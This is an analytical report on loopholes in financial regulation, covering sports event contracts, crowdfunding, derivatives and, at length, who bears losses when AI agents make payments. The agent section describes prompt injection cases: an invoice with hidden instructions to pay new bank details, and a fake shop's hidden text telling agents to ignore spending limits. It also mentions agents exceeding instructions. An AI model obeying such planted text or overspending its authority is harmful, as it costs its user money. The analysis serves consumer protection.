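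State and federal protections mostly deal with different harms, so customers would be safest with both. The Ninth Circuit rejected Kalshi's claim that it could not comply with both state and federal law. But to comply, Kalshi would have to get a licence in each state that offers one and leave the other states, and it would lose its main advantage over the sportsbooks.

### What Congress and the CFTC wrote in 2010

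Dodd-Frank's drafters anticipated sports contracts. In July 2010, shortly before the Senate passed the Act, Senator Dianne Feinstein asked whether the CFTC would have the power to stop contracts that were really gambling. Blanche Lincoln, who chaired the committee responsible for derivatives, said it would. She said it would be easy to build event contracts around the Super Bowl, the Kentucky Derby or the Masters golf tournament, and that they would serve no real commercial purpose. The exchange is in the Congressional Record.

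The CFTC understood the risk too. In 2008 it asked the public how it should treat event contracts, and then took no further action. When it adopted its ban in 2011, it said the aim was to "prevent gambling through the futures markets". Kalshi agreed as late as 2024. To show that its election contracts were not gaming, it told a federal appeals court that the "classic example" of a gaming contract was one on the outcome of a sporting event, and that Congress "did not want sports betting to be conducted on derivatives markets".

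The safeguard depended on the agency's willingness to use it. Under self-certification a contract trades unless the CFTC objects, and the statute says only that the CFTC "may" find a gaming contract contrary to the public interest. The 2011 ban did not define "gaming", and nearly every attempt to apply it has led to a dispute, according to the law firm Cahill. Congress anticipated these contracts but did not plan for a CFTC that would welcome them. It also seems to have missed the effect on state law. The Ninth Circuit observed that nobody suggested the CFTC was a national gambling regulator until more than a decade after the Act passed.

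Lincoln herself later joined six other former members of Congress in a brief supporting Kalshi in the Third Circuit.

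## What the four historical cases share, and who saw them coming

Free bank accounts, ride-hailing, stablecoin rewards and sports contracts all became large businesses where separately written rules met. An analyst could look in current law for any features the cases share.

| | Fintech accounts | Ride-hailing | Stablecoin rewards | Sports contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that combined | Card-fee cap with a small-bank exemption; insurance for pooled deposits | Employment test; licence for "prearranged" rides; personal car insurance; arbitration law | Ban on interest from issuers; exclusion of stablecoins from securities law | Self-certification by exchanges; broad definition of "swap"; exclusive federal jurisdiction |
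| Trigger that failed | "More than $10 billion in assets"; bank failure | "Employee"; taxi licensing | "Issuer" | "Gaming", which the 2011 ban did not define |
| Change that made it pay | Cheaper software, venture capital, higher charges at large banks | Phone apps | Treasury bills paying far more than savings accounts | Legal betting in most states; a CFTC that stopped objecting |
| Years from last rule to mass use | Up to 14 (2011 to 2025) | 4 from the 2011 arbitration ruling, 26 from the 1989 employment test | None: rewards came at least 18 months before the Act | 7 from the end of the federal limit on state betting, 15 from Dodd-Frank |
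| Who warned in advance | No early warning identified | No early warning identified | Senator Hickenlooper, 2025 | Senators Feinstein and Lincoln, 2010; the CFTC, 2011 |
| How the opening closed | Still open | California closed the insurance gap in 2014; voters kept contractor status in 2020 | Still open | In dispute; states have won in three of four appeals courts |

The waiting times range from zero to 26 years, depending on which rule counts as the last. Nobody could have chosen between the two starting dates for ride-hailing before Uber succeeded. The four-instalment limit in lending law had existed for more than 40 years before pay-in-four lenders used it to build a mass market.

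New technology explains only part of the timing. Ride-hailing needed phone apps, but stablecoin rewards became attractive because interest rates were high, and sports contracts spread after betting law and the CFTC's attitude changed.

### How often each feature appears

All four cases involve a new go-between. Synapse and the app companies stood between savers and banks, Uber between drivers and passengers, and Coinbase between savers and the coin's issuer. Kalshi is a looser fit, because it replaced the bookmaker with an exchange where customers take opposite sides of a bet.

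In two of the cases, the opening came from a rule that binds a type of firm instead of an activity. The card-fee cap binds large banks and the interest ban binds issuers, so other companies could lawfully charge higher fees or pay interest. Sports contracts partly fit, because the federal protection that Kalshi claims depends on trading at an approved exchange. Ride-hailing does not fit, because employment law and car insurance depend on what people do, and Uber relied on doubt about how to describe what its drivers did.

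There is good evidence only in the fintech case that customers believed an old protection still applied. Yotta told its savers their accounts were FDIC insured. Coinbase's customers may mistake rewards for bank interest, and Uber's early drivers may have assumed their own insurance covered them while they waited for a request, but the evidence for both is thin. People who buy sports contracts probably know they are betting.

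Numerical thresholds created openings only in fintech, through the $10 billion limit for banks and the four-instalment limit for loans.

### What four successes can prove

People study these cases because each one led to a large business. The cases can therefore show how often successful openings involved a go-between, but a forecaster needs to know how often an opening with a go-between turns into a business.

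A feature can appear in every famous case and still be a poor guide to which openings in the law will matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that current law contains 1,000 openings and that ten of them will grow into something large. All ten involve a go-between, but so do half of the other 990. An analyst who flags every opening with a go-between will be right about ten of 505, or about 2 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for picking at random.

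Four cases are also a very small sample. Even if only 47 per cent of successful openings had a go-between, there would be about a one in twenty chance that four chosen at random all had one, and these four were not chosen at random.

### The fraud that critics expected from crowdfunding

American equity crowdfunding is a useful comparison because the outcome critics feared has not clearly occurred. The JOBS Act of 2012 let small companies sell shares and debt online to ordinary people without registering the sale with the SEC. The limit was $1 million a year at first and has been $5 million since 2021. The law set numerical thresholds, created a new kind of intermediary called a funding portal, and opened the market to inexperienced investors, so it looked prone to trouble.

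*Crowdfunding's Culture of Noncompliance* (Bullard, 2020) collects the predictions. Critics expected a "wild west" of fraud, and law professor Michael Dorff wrote that equity crowdfunding was "effectively going to be a con game". Others predicted that hardly anyone would use the rules because they were so burdensome.

Companies did use them, on a modest scale. *Analysis of Crowdfunding Under the JOBS Act* (Huang and Ivanov 2025), a study by two SEC economists, counts 8,492 offerings between the launch in May 2016 and the end of 2024. Of these, 3,869 reported raising money, about $1.3 billion in total. The true total is probably higher, because some successful companies never reported the amount. The median successful offering raised $113,000.

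*Reg CF*, from the trade publication Crowdfund Insider, reported no fraud in the first three years. The SEC brought its first charges under the crowdfunding rules in September 2021, more than five years after the launch, according to Chomczyk's *SEC Brings First Charges Involving Regulation Crowdfunding*. The case concerned two cannabis and hemp companies. The SEC also charged the portal that hosted their offerings, alleging that it ignored "red flags" (*The SEC's First Crowdfunding Case Targets a Portal*, 2021).

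A lack of prosecutions is weak evidence that there was little fraud. Bullard checked 362 offerings from the first 13 months and found that almost half lacked complete financial statements with the required level of review. Only 61 per cent of companies filed their first annual report, and barely a quarter of those that owed two reports filed both. Annual reports are the only regular source of information about what a company did with the money, and a promoter who has stolen it has the least reason to file one. Bullard concluded that the data needed to test the fraud predictions did not exist.

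Filing has not improved since. Schwartz (2025) reports in *Ghosting the Crowd* that most crowdfunded companies do not provide the annual report. The crowdfunding analysts Kingscrowd found reports for 31.4 per cent of rounds that closed in 2022 and 19 per cent of those that closed in 2025. There are also newer accusations. In *Shark Tank*, an investigation of companies that market shares to small investors, Arnold says he has made extensive filings with the SEC about potential securities fraud.

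The evidence so far is against fraud on the scale of a "con game", but there is little evidence about smaller frauds. Fear of fraud also shaped the law, whose crowdfunding chapter has "Deterring Fraud" in its title. Someone with an income of $60,000 and few assets can invest at most $3,000 a year across all such offerings, which limits what they can lose to any one fraud. Congress may therefore have prevented some of the predicted harm by taking the risk seriously.

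Schwartz's forecast also failed. He had argued that companies would report to their investors to protect their reputations, a mechanism he now calls "illusory". Neither the critics nor the optimists foresaw that the main problem would be thousands of small companies that stopped writing to their investors.

### Born's warning about derivatives

Brooksley Born chaired the CFTC from 1996 to 1999 and tried to review the rules for over-the-counter derivatives, which two parties negotiate privately instead of trading on an exchange. The CFTC had exempted many of these contracts from its rules in 1993, provided that the parties were financially sophisticated and tailored the terms to each deal. By 1998 some contracts were becoming standardised and less experienced users were entering the market, so the exemption no longer fit the market.

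In *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), released on 7 May, the CFTC asked whether the exemption was still appropriate. It also asked about capital, record-keeping, reporting and sales practices. The paper put the face value of three common types of contract at $28.7 trillion, up 62 per cent in eighteen months. The agency proposed no rule, promised that any new restriction would apply only to future deals, and said it had "no preconceived result in mind".

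The Treasury secretary and the chairmen of the Federal Reserve and the SEC objected the same day in a *Joint Statement* (Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt, 1998). They expressed "grave concerns", questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction and worried that the paper would cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts. The worry had some basis. Born told the Senate that July that a contract outside the exemption could be an illegal future and might also break state gambling law (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998). She saw this as a reason to update the exemption, while her opponents wanted her to stop.

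Both sides expected losses. Born's testimony quoted Greenspan as saying, on the day of the paper's release, that nobody would know how vulnerable the market was until events tested it, and that "eventually that's going to happen". Even so, Summers, then deputy Treasury secretary, called the paper a matter of "serious concern" in *Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry*. POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* quotes a White House budget analyst's email from that June describing a draft bill to bar the CFTC from making rules until after the 2000 fiscal year.

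In September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which had less than $5 billion of capital, nearly defaulted on derivatives with a face value of $1.25 trillion. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a rescue by fourteen of the fund's trading partners. Congress nevertheless passed the moratorium a few weeks later. In December 2000 it removed these derivatives from the CFTC's jurisdiction, in the same Act that later let Kalshi list contracts without approval. The campaign group Better Markets (2025) calls that Act the legal foundation for the market's explosive growth.

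The face value of the market rose more than sevenfold by June 2008, to $672.6 trillion. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on $79 billion of risky mortgage securities without setting aside enough capital, and the government eventually committed over $180 billion to rescue it. Born (2011) takes these figures in *Deregulation* from the report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which blamed the 2000 Act in part. Born sat on the commission, so it was not an independent judge of her warning. Dodd-Frank later required firms to report all such contracts to data repositories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress*.

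### Failing to foresee and failing to act

Better forecasting would have made little difference in the cases of derivatives, stablecoin rewards and sports contracts. Senior officials heard the warning about derivatives and suppressed the inquiry, and senators had raised the other two problems before the laws passed.

The gap in ride-hailing insurance was a failure of foresight, and California closed it within nine months of the fatal crash. An analyst who compared the personal and commercial policies in 2013 could have found the gap, and probably nobody would have resisted closing it.

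The fintech case involved both failures. Bernanke had feared that the small-bank exemption would not work, but nearly the opposite happened. Synapse and Evolve allegedly knew about the missing money for months before the freeze.

Born is famous because her warning came true. Dorff's prediction about crowdfunding was at least as confident and turned out to be wrong, but few people now hold it against him. Counting only the warnings that came true makes the people who gave them look more reliable than they were.

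### Why old warnings look clearer than they were

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once its outcome is known. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested it on 76 Stanford students with a recorded story about a city and its new drawbridge. Employing a bridge operator through the winter would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage. The operator was therefore worth the cost only if the chance of a flood was above 10 per cent a year.

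Some students heard the evidence as members of a planning committee before any flood. Others heard it as jurors after a flood and were told to judge the city by what it knew at the time. Only 24 per cent of the planners would have hired the operator, but 57 per cent of the jurors thought the city should have done so. Half the jurors also heard a judge's warning about hindsight, which made almost no difference. Of those who heard it, 56 per cent found against the city, compared with 58 per cent of the others.

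The sample was small, and the students decided alone rather than discussing the case as a jury would. The result also doesn't show which group judged the risk more accurately, since the planners may have been too relaxed. Still, it is a good reason to distrust the row of early warnings in the table. In 2010, when Feinstein asked her question about gambling, federal law still stopped most states from authorising sports betting, and a nationwide market in football contracts would have seemed remote, even though the question looks prophetic today.

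Hindsight also makes Born's paper look more prescient than it was. It did not predict a housing crash or an insurer's collapse, and it invited evidence for looser rules as well as tighter ones. Reading the original documents and listing reasons why events might have gone differently both help counter hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski note that earlier experiments reduced the bias by making people state such reasons, but merely asking jurors to imagine other outcomes did not work in their own study.

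### Specific patches and general standards

Lawmakers can close a gap with a specific rule that names the activity or firm that caused the trouble. They can also adopt a general anti-avoidance standard, which lets an authority look past the legal form of an arrangement whose main purpose is to escape a rule.

A patch works well when lawmakers know what they want to stop. In June 2010 the CFTC decided that proposed futures on cinema box-office takings were lawful. Dodd-Frank, signed the next month, banned them by name, according to the CFTC's official history. The same Act left gaming contracts to the agency's judgement. If Congress had also named sports results, Kalshi would have had far less room to argue for its sports contracts.

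The weakness of a patch is that companies can see exactly where to stop to avoid it. Crowdfunding companies must pay for an accountant's review or an audit once the maximum they seek passes certain amounts. Huang and Ivanov found small clusters of offerings around $0.5 million and $1.2 million to $1.3 million, near the audit thresholds, and much larger clusters near the legal caps on fundraising.

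The best evidence on general standards comes from tax. Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule that lets the tax authority deny the benefit of a transaction with no substantial purpose except saving tax. *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2024) compared firms in countries that adopted or strengthened such a rule with firms elsewhere and found a significant fall in tax avoidance. *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance* (Leung, Richardson and Taylor, 2019) found a fall among 517 Chinese firms after China introduced its rule in 2008, although other changes that year could explain part of it.

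Cowx and Kerr found the strongest effect in countries where the taxpayer has the burden of proof. The OCC's final stablecoin rule dropped the proposal to put this burden on issuers. If tax is a fair guide, the OCC kept the flexibility of a general standard but gave up the part that makes it effective. A general standard may be easier to apply in tax, though, because companies file returns every year and the benefit of an arrangement is a sum of money.

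A general standard also needs an authority willing to use it. The CFTC's power to block contracts "contrary to the public interest" was very broad, but it had no effect while the agency supported the exchanges. Courts can also be slow to apply a general standard. Arbitration clauses kept most Uber drivers' claims from being decided under California's flexible nine-factor test, while British judges were able to look beyond the terms of Uber's contracts.

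General standards leave honest firms less certain about which arrangements an official will reject. That uncertainty was also the strongest argument against Born's paper. Poland's constitutional court struck down the country's first general tax rule in 2004, about a year after it took effect.

In *How to Fix the Crowdfunding Compliance Crisis* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Schwartz proposes a fix for missing annual reports that would not depend on an active regulator. Portals would hold back 1 per cent of the money raised, or $1,000 if that is more, until the company files its first report on time. A company that raised the median $113,000 would have $1,130 at stake. That might persuade a business with three employees to file once, but it would have no money at stake when the second report came due.

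## AI agents that pay: who bears the loss from a wrong purchase

Under payments law, a bank usually has to refund a payment that the account holder did not authorise. If she did authorise it, she usually bears the loss and has to try to recover the money from whoever received it. Legislators drew this line to separate customers from thieves. An AI agent that buys the wrong thing fits neither category well, because it has the customer's permission to shop but she may never have seen the purchase.

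### How an agent pays in late 2026

The simplest way for an agent to pay is with the customer's own details. She gives the agent a card number, the agent types it into an ordinary checkout page, and the shop and the bank see a normal online order. Some people also hand over their bank passwords. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that agents were operating inside customers' accounts at large American banks, although most banks require customers to log in themselves.

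Chat assistants have begun to offer wallets, including ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in mid-November 2026 after shelving an earlier checkout feature that year. Wagman (2026) explains in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that OpenAI's agents can pay shops, but the user must approve each purchase. Shops handle delivery and returns, and the user keeps her card's dispute rights. Wagman, a Harvard fellow who founded an AI company, doubts that the approval step will last, because an agent that needs it is only "a faster checkout button".

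Visa and Mastercard have been developing tokens for agents. A token replaces the card number and works only for a specific purpose, and the customer can set spending limits on it. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), an article by the law firm Freshfields, describes other arrangements. Some payment platforms admit only registered agents. Others use a wallet that the customer fills in advance, so the agent can't spend more than the balance. An agent can also use open banking, in which a bank lets an outside company start payments from a customer's account with the customer's consent.

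A signed mandate adds a record of what the customer wanted. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the customer's request becomes a structured document that can cover the product, price limit and timing. The customer signs it with a cryptographic key, so anyone who receives it can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. When the agent buys something, the shop or payment company can compare the purchase with the mandate.

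Machines can also pay each other in stablecoins. Cards are poorly suited to very small payments because even the capped American debit fee starts at 21 cents, and an agent may want to buy five cents' worth of data. Under x402, a protocol that Coinbase introduced in 2025, a website responds to the agent's request with a price, the agent's wallet signs a transfer for that amount, and the site releases the data. The payment involves no bank or card company that could handle a complaint.

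Agents' share of shopping is small but growing quickly. The British department store John Lewis says that AI agents account for 2.5 per cent of searches, up from 0.3 per cent a year earlier, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the London security institute RUSI. The figure doesn't show how often an agent went on to pay. OpenAI's retreat from its first checkout feature is weak evidence that people are more willing to let a chatbot search for products than buy them.

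### Regulation E and software that is not a "person"

In the United States, Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards and electronic transfers from personal accounts. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the most a customer can lose depends on how quickly she reports the problem. If a thief takes $2,000 with a stolen debit card and the owner reports the theft within two business days of learning of it, she bears at most $50 and the bank bears the rest. If she reports it later, she can lose up to $500. If she lets more than 60 days pass after the bank sends a statement showing the theft, she can also lose whatever the thief takes from then until she reports it. The bank can hold her liable for these amounts only if it has already told her about her liability and how to report a problem, according to Consumer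 Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*.

These limits apply only to an "unauthorised" transfer, which is one that someone other than the customer started without actual authority and that brought the customer no benefit. The definition in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, also excludes transfers by anyone the customer "furnished" with the means of access (a card, a code or anything else that can start a transfer), unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer use it.

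Suppose a father lends his son his debit card for groceries and the son buys a games console. The father bears the loss because the bank could not know what he had told his son. Similarly, a bank may see what an AI agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report on a banking conference in November.

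The wording is harder to apply to software. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. If the agent is the customer's tool, like a web browser, then she started the transfer herself and it cannot be unauthorised. If the company running the agent started it, that company counts as a person, but the customer gave it the means of access, so the exclusion applies. Either way, she bears the loss. She could still argue that a third party started the transfer, which is plausible if a scammer took control of the agent but would not help if the agent made a mistake.

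The agent's provider could itself fall under Regulation E, which defines "financial institution" to include a company that issues a means of access and agrees with the customer to provide transfers, even if a bank holds the money. In December 2021 the CFPB interpreted this definition for person-to-person payment apps, in terms that the bankers' association OBA (2022) called unfavourable for banks. An app login can be the means of access, so an AI company that issued its own payment login might owe customers the same investigations and refunds as a bank, but only for unauthorised transfers. A wallet that only stores the details of existing cards is less likely to make its provider a financial institution.

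### Credit cards

The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. If someone without authority orders online using only the card's details, the cardholder owes nothing. America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser* complains that these limits are "much more expansive" than those in Regulation E.

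Credit card rules probably won't protect a cardholder whose agent overspends either. Use of a card is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Under the official comments, if a cardholder gives her card to a relative or coworker who then exceeds the authority she gave, she is liable until she tells the issuer that this person may no longer use it. The comments refer to a "person", but it is hard to see why a court would treat her better for delegating to software than to a relative.

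Cardholders have an advantage when there is fraud, because the comments treat a transaction as unauthorised if someone initiated it through fraud, even without obtaining the card. A cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, and need not pay the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. This right depends on whether the goods arrived, so the agent's status doesn't matter.

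The credit card limits also protect small businesses, but Regulation E does not. An issuer can negotiate different terms only with an organisation that has at least ten cards from that issuer for its employees. A company with three employees that lets an agent buy supplies is therefore safer with a business credit card than with a business debit card.

### Consent and authentication in Britain and the EU

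Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with her bank. Coyle explains in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that the bank must otherwise refund her, unless it can show that she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The regulations implement an EU directive, so the main rules are much the same in EU countries.

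A customer can consent to payments in advance instead of approving each one. This allows an agent to pay for her, but it leaves open what she has consented to. Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* gives the example of a user who allows an agent to spend £100 a month and so never authorises any particular purchase. The law firm expects regulators to divide authorisation into two stages, in which the user grants a budget and each payment is then checked against it. The RUSI commentary distinguishes between authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details and freedom to choose whom to pay. Current rules do not settle which of the two a customer grants when she sets up an agent.

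British and EU banks must also apply strong customer authentication to most electronic payments. The customer has to provide two of three things: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. A bank that fails to do this when required generally has to refund her. An agent has no fingerprint, so either the customer approves each payment on her phone, or she authenticates once and the agent then presents a token valid for a limited time and purpose. According to Freshfields, no current rule explicitly provides for authentication by anything other than a human. If a court rejected such a token, the bank would probably have to refund every payment made with it, so banks have good reason to want this settled before agents become common.

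Britain also protects people who authorise a payment because a fraudster deceived them. Since October 2024 the sending bank has had to reimburse the victim of such an "authorised push payment" scam in most cases, up to £85,000, and the receiving bank pays half the cost. This split gives the receiving bank a reason to keep scammers from opening accounts. The scheme, which has no equivalent in the EU directive, covers consumers, charities and very small businesses.

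The reimbursement rules define a scam as dishonest conduct that serves to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer". RUSI gives the example of a small business whose agent settles invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details (prompt injection), and the agent pays. The owner has not clicked on anything or been deceived. The bank can say that the owner authorised the agent to pay invoices, which defeats a claim for an unauthorised payment, and that the fraudster deceived only software, which defeats a claim under the scam rules. Uber drivers faced a similar gap in 2013 between two insurance policies that were each reasonable on their own.

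### A $200 errand that costs $2,000

Suppose a customer asks an agent to spend up to $200 on folding chairs for a party. She has given it full use of a payment method, so the $200 limit exists only in her request.

First, suppose the agent misreads the $200 in the request as the price of each chair and orders ten from an honest shop for $2,000. The shop delivers them.

If she used a debit card, she almost certainly bears the loss, because she furnished the card details and a bank could call the ten chairs she received a benefit. The result is the same for a credit card, under the comment about coworkers. Her best hope is the shop's returns policy, since American law gives no general right to return goods bought online.

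If the same purchase happened in Britain, with a £200 limit and a £2,000 bank transfer, either the buyer or her bank could bear the loss. If the bank had the £200 limit on record for this agent and paid £2,000 anyway, she never consented to the payment in the agreed form, and the bank should refund her. If she had set the limit only in her conversation with the agent, the bank has a good argument that she gave the agent general authority. If she approved the payment on her phone without reading the amount, the bank's argument is close to conclusive. The scam rules don't help her, because nobody deceived anyone. But British and EU law allows buyers to cancel most online orders within 14 days, so she can return the chairs, perhaps at the cost of postage. This right would not cover a flight or a hotel booking for a fixed date.

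If an agent pays in stablecoins, the transfer is usually final, so the buyer would depend entirely on the shop for a refund. The CFPB proposed in January 2025 to apply Regulation E to stablecoin wallets, but withdrew the proposal that May. Wallets that buyers control themselves are probably outside the regulation anyway, because no institution holds the account. The GENIUS Act regulates issuers' reserves but gives buyers no right to a refund of a mistaken payment.

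Now suppose the agent understands the request but finds a fake shop. Hidden text on the page tells automated visitors to treat a $2,000 "refundable deposit" as outside any spending limit. The agent pays the deposit, and the shop never sends the chairs.

A debit card customer would argue that the scammer started the transfer by taking control of the agent. Her bank would reply that the agent started the transfer, using details she had given it. American banks generally treat a payment as authorised when a customer is tricked into sending it herself, so a customer whose agent is tricked starts from a weak position. She may still recover the money through the card network's dispute process, which covers goods that never arrive. If the scammer later uses the card number for a second charge, that is ordinary theft and the $50 limit applies.

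With a credit card, she can dispute the charge solely because the chairs never arrived, and she probably gets all her money back. The issuer normally recovers the money from the fake shop's bank. This is the clearest result of the eight, and the rule behind it doesn't require anyone to decide what the agent is.

In Britain, the outcome depends on the definition of a scam, which is unsettled. If deceiving a customer's agent counts as deceiving the customer, she gets her £2,000 back and the two banks bear about £1,000 each. If it does not, and the payment was authorised, she bears the whole loss. A customer who paid in stablecoins has almost no recourse, because a scammer can move the coins on within minutes.

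| Payment method | Agent misreads the request | Scammer's page misleads the agent |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card | Customer loses $2,000, unless the shop takes the chairs back | Probably the customer, unless a card network dispute succeeds |
| US credit card | Customer loses $2,000, unless the shop takes the chairs back | Card issuer at first, then usually the fake shop's bank |
| UK bank transfer | Customer, unless the bank held a limit or skipped authentication; she can usually cancel within 14 days | Unsettled: the two banks about £1,000 each, or the customer £2,000 |
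| Stablecoin | Customer loses $2,000, unless the shop agrees to a refund | Customer loses $2,000 |

The table omits the agent's provider because payments law assigns it none of the loss. The customer could sue the provider, but $1,800 is too little to justify most lawsuits. In Britain, Coyle notes, she could claim under consumer law that the provider performed its service badly, but the remedies are repair, repeat performance or a price reduction. A price reduction on a monthly subscription would cover a small fraction of the chairs' price. Product liability rarely covers a loss of money alone.

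### Banks rewrite their terms

American banks are already addressing this question in their customer agreements, before a court has ruled. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* tells customers that from 24 November 2026 the bank may treat requests made through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agreement itself deems an agent's transactions to be "initiated and authorized directly by you" and states in capitals that customers use agents at their own risk.

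Citi changed its terms in the same month. 송 (2026) reported in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* that Citi now treats everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent. PNC and Citizens have also revised their terms, after JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America did.

These clauses probably have less legal force than they appear to. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let a consumer sign away the rights it gives her, and under Regulation E an agreement can reduce her liability but not increase it. If a criminal breaks into an AI company, steals a customer's login and empties her account, she has a strong claim that the transfer was unauthorised, whatever Citi's terms provide, because she gave the login to the company and not to the criminal. The clauses matter more where the law is unclear, as in the debit card scam above, and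 where customers read them and never make a claim.

Several banks have also restricted outside agents. Citi does not let them log in to accounts or carry out transactions, though customers can give some providers read-only access (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America is limiting access until it has protocols for deciding who is liable, and wants a human to approve money leaving an account. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, urged customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer".

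The banks' security concern is real. Mills reported that many of them cannot tell whether an agent is following its user's instructions, and that some have seen agents take actions that appeared independent of those instructions. Freshfields adds that several payments in quick succession usually point to a compromised account, but an agent can make such payments legitimately. Blocking agents also protects the banks' cheapest source of funds, as well as their customers. The banks have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more.

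### What regulators have said

PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that US regulators were examining whether banks' new terms allocate liability unfairly. They could find a violation even if the terms comply with Regulation E, because federal law separately prohibits unfair practices, as the CFPB's case against Synapse showed. At the November banking conference, an enforcement attorney from New York said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test consumer-protection law and lead to litigation.

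British officials have spoken more openly about changing the rules. Nikhil Rathi, who heads the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said that accountability "must remain clear" when firms use agents, but that traditional rule-making would not keep pace. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said the biggest issues include how users give consent and who is liable for mistaken or fraudulent transactions. She thought it unrealistic to keep a human involved in everything an agent does. Her view is hard to reconcile with Bank of America's and is probably the better forecast, since people who use an agent to save time will tire of approving its purchases, and those who approve dozens a week will check each one poorly.

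An FCA review led by Sheldon Mills should prompt the authority to reconsider which activities need its authorisation (its "regulatory perimeter"). Pinsent Masons suggests that starting agents' payments could become a new regulated category, which would bring AI providers under payments law. None of these statements has yet changed who bears the loss from a wrong purchase.

British banks may also have less freedom to block agents than American ones. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and Freshfields asks whether this obliges a bank to accommodate agents if its customers want to use them. The duty could also require a bank to block an unsafe agent. The FCA told firms in 2024 that weak scam detection was a form of foreseeable harm, and it might take the same view of a bank that allowed agents without adapting its fraud checks.

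The card networks' announcements, as Freshfields describes them, concern tokens and spending controls. These determine what an agent can spend, but not who bears the loss when it makes a wrong purchase.

### Whether mandates and contracts fill the gap

The industry argues that new law may be unnecessary because signed mandates would prove what the customer authorised, and contracts between banks, shops and AI companies would allocate any remaining loss.

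The first part works well against simple overspending. If the customer had signed a mandate for $200 in total and the card network had refused anything above it, both of the $2,000 payments would have failed and she could have lost at most $200. A token with a fixed limit or a wallet holding $200 would do the same without a signature. Because these controls prevent losses instead of leaving people to dispute them afterwards, they are the best reason to think the gap will cause less harm than the table suggests.

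A mandate is less useful when the error comes before the signature. The assistant that misread the customer's request is likely to be the one that turns it into a structured mandate, which might then cover ten chairs at up to $200 each. If she signs it on her phone without noticing the error, the bank has cryptographic proof that she authorised up to $2,000, and she is worse off than with no mandate.

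Mandates also do little to control purchases within the spending limit. Wagman describes an agent with $5,000 for a family holiday that books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is authorised and every seller delivers. Wagman proposes richer mandates that record the user's priorities and when the agent must ask, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That condition would make the agent ask before booking the flights, but a user who could list every such condition in advance would have little need for an agent's judgement. Wagman also wants agents to owe their users a duty of loyalty, in case providers start to earn fees from the shops their agents choose. Coyle notes that a provider which presents a paid preference as the best choice may be liable for misrepresentation, but the customer would first have to find out about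 the payment.

Freshfields suggests that banks share risk with agent developers by contract. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so this could work for a registered agent using a network's token, but not for an agent that logs in with a customer's password, whose maker has no contract with the bank. The bank also has little loss to share if it owes the customer nothing, and a contract that decides which company pays for a refund doesn't give the customer a right to one.

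Wagman cites the card industry's switch to chip cards as a model for private rules on agents. The card networks announced that whichever party had not adopted the chip would bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. But federal law had already capped the cardholder's share at $50, so the companies were dividing the rest, which they could not pass on to her. Companies can still pass on losses from agents' wrong purchases to customers, and the terms that banks adopted in November pass on as much as possible. Wagman expects private standards to be weak on liability because every company that helps write them would prefer the loss to fall on someone else.

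There are good reasons to leave some of the loss with customers. They choose the agent and write its instructions, and if banks refunded every regretted purchase, people could keep the goods and falsely blame the agent. A mandate, which records what the customer authorized, would help expose such claims. But customers cannot inspect the model or train it to read "up to $200" correctly and ignore hidden text. The provider can do both, and would have more reason to if it had to pay for the failures.

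Making providers cover these losses might also cost little. If one purchase in 10,000 overspent by $1,800, and nobody recovered any of the money, refunds would cost an average of 18 cents per purchase. That error rate is invented, and at one purchase in 100 the average cost would be $18. A provider can measure its own rate from its records and disputes, but a bank that sees only the payment would have to guess the rate when pricing the risk.

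## AI assistants that give financial advice without a licence

When an AI assistant only gives financial advice, the user moves the money herself, so she has clearly authorised the payment and cannot recover it under payments law. If the advice was bad, she has to turn to the rules on financial advisers, liability law or consumer protection law.

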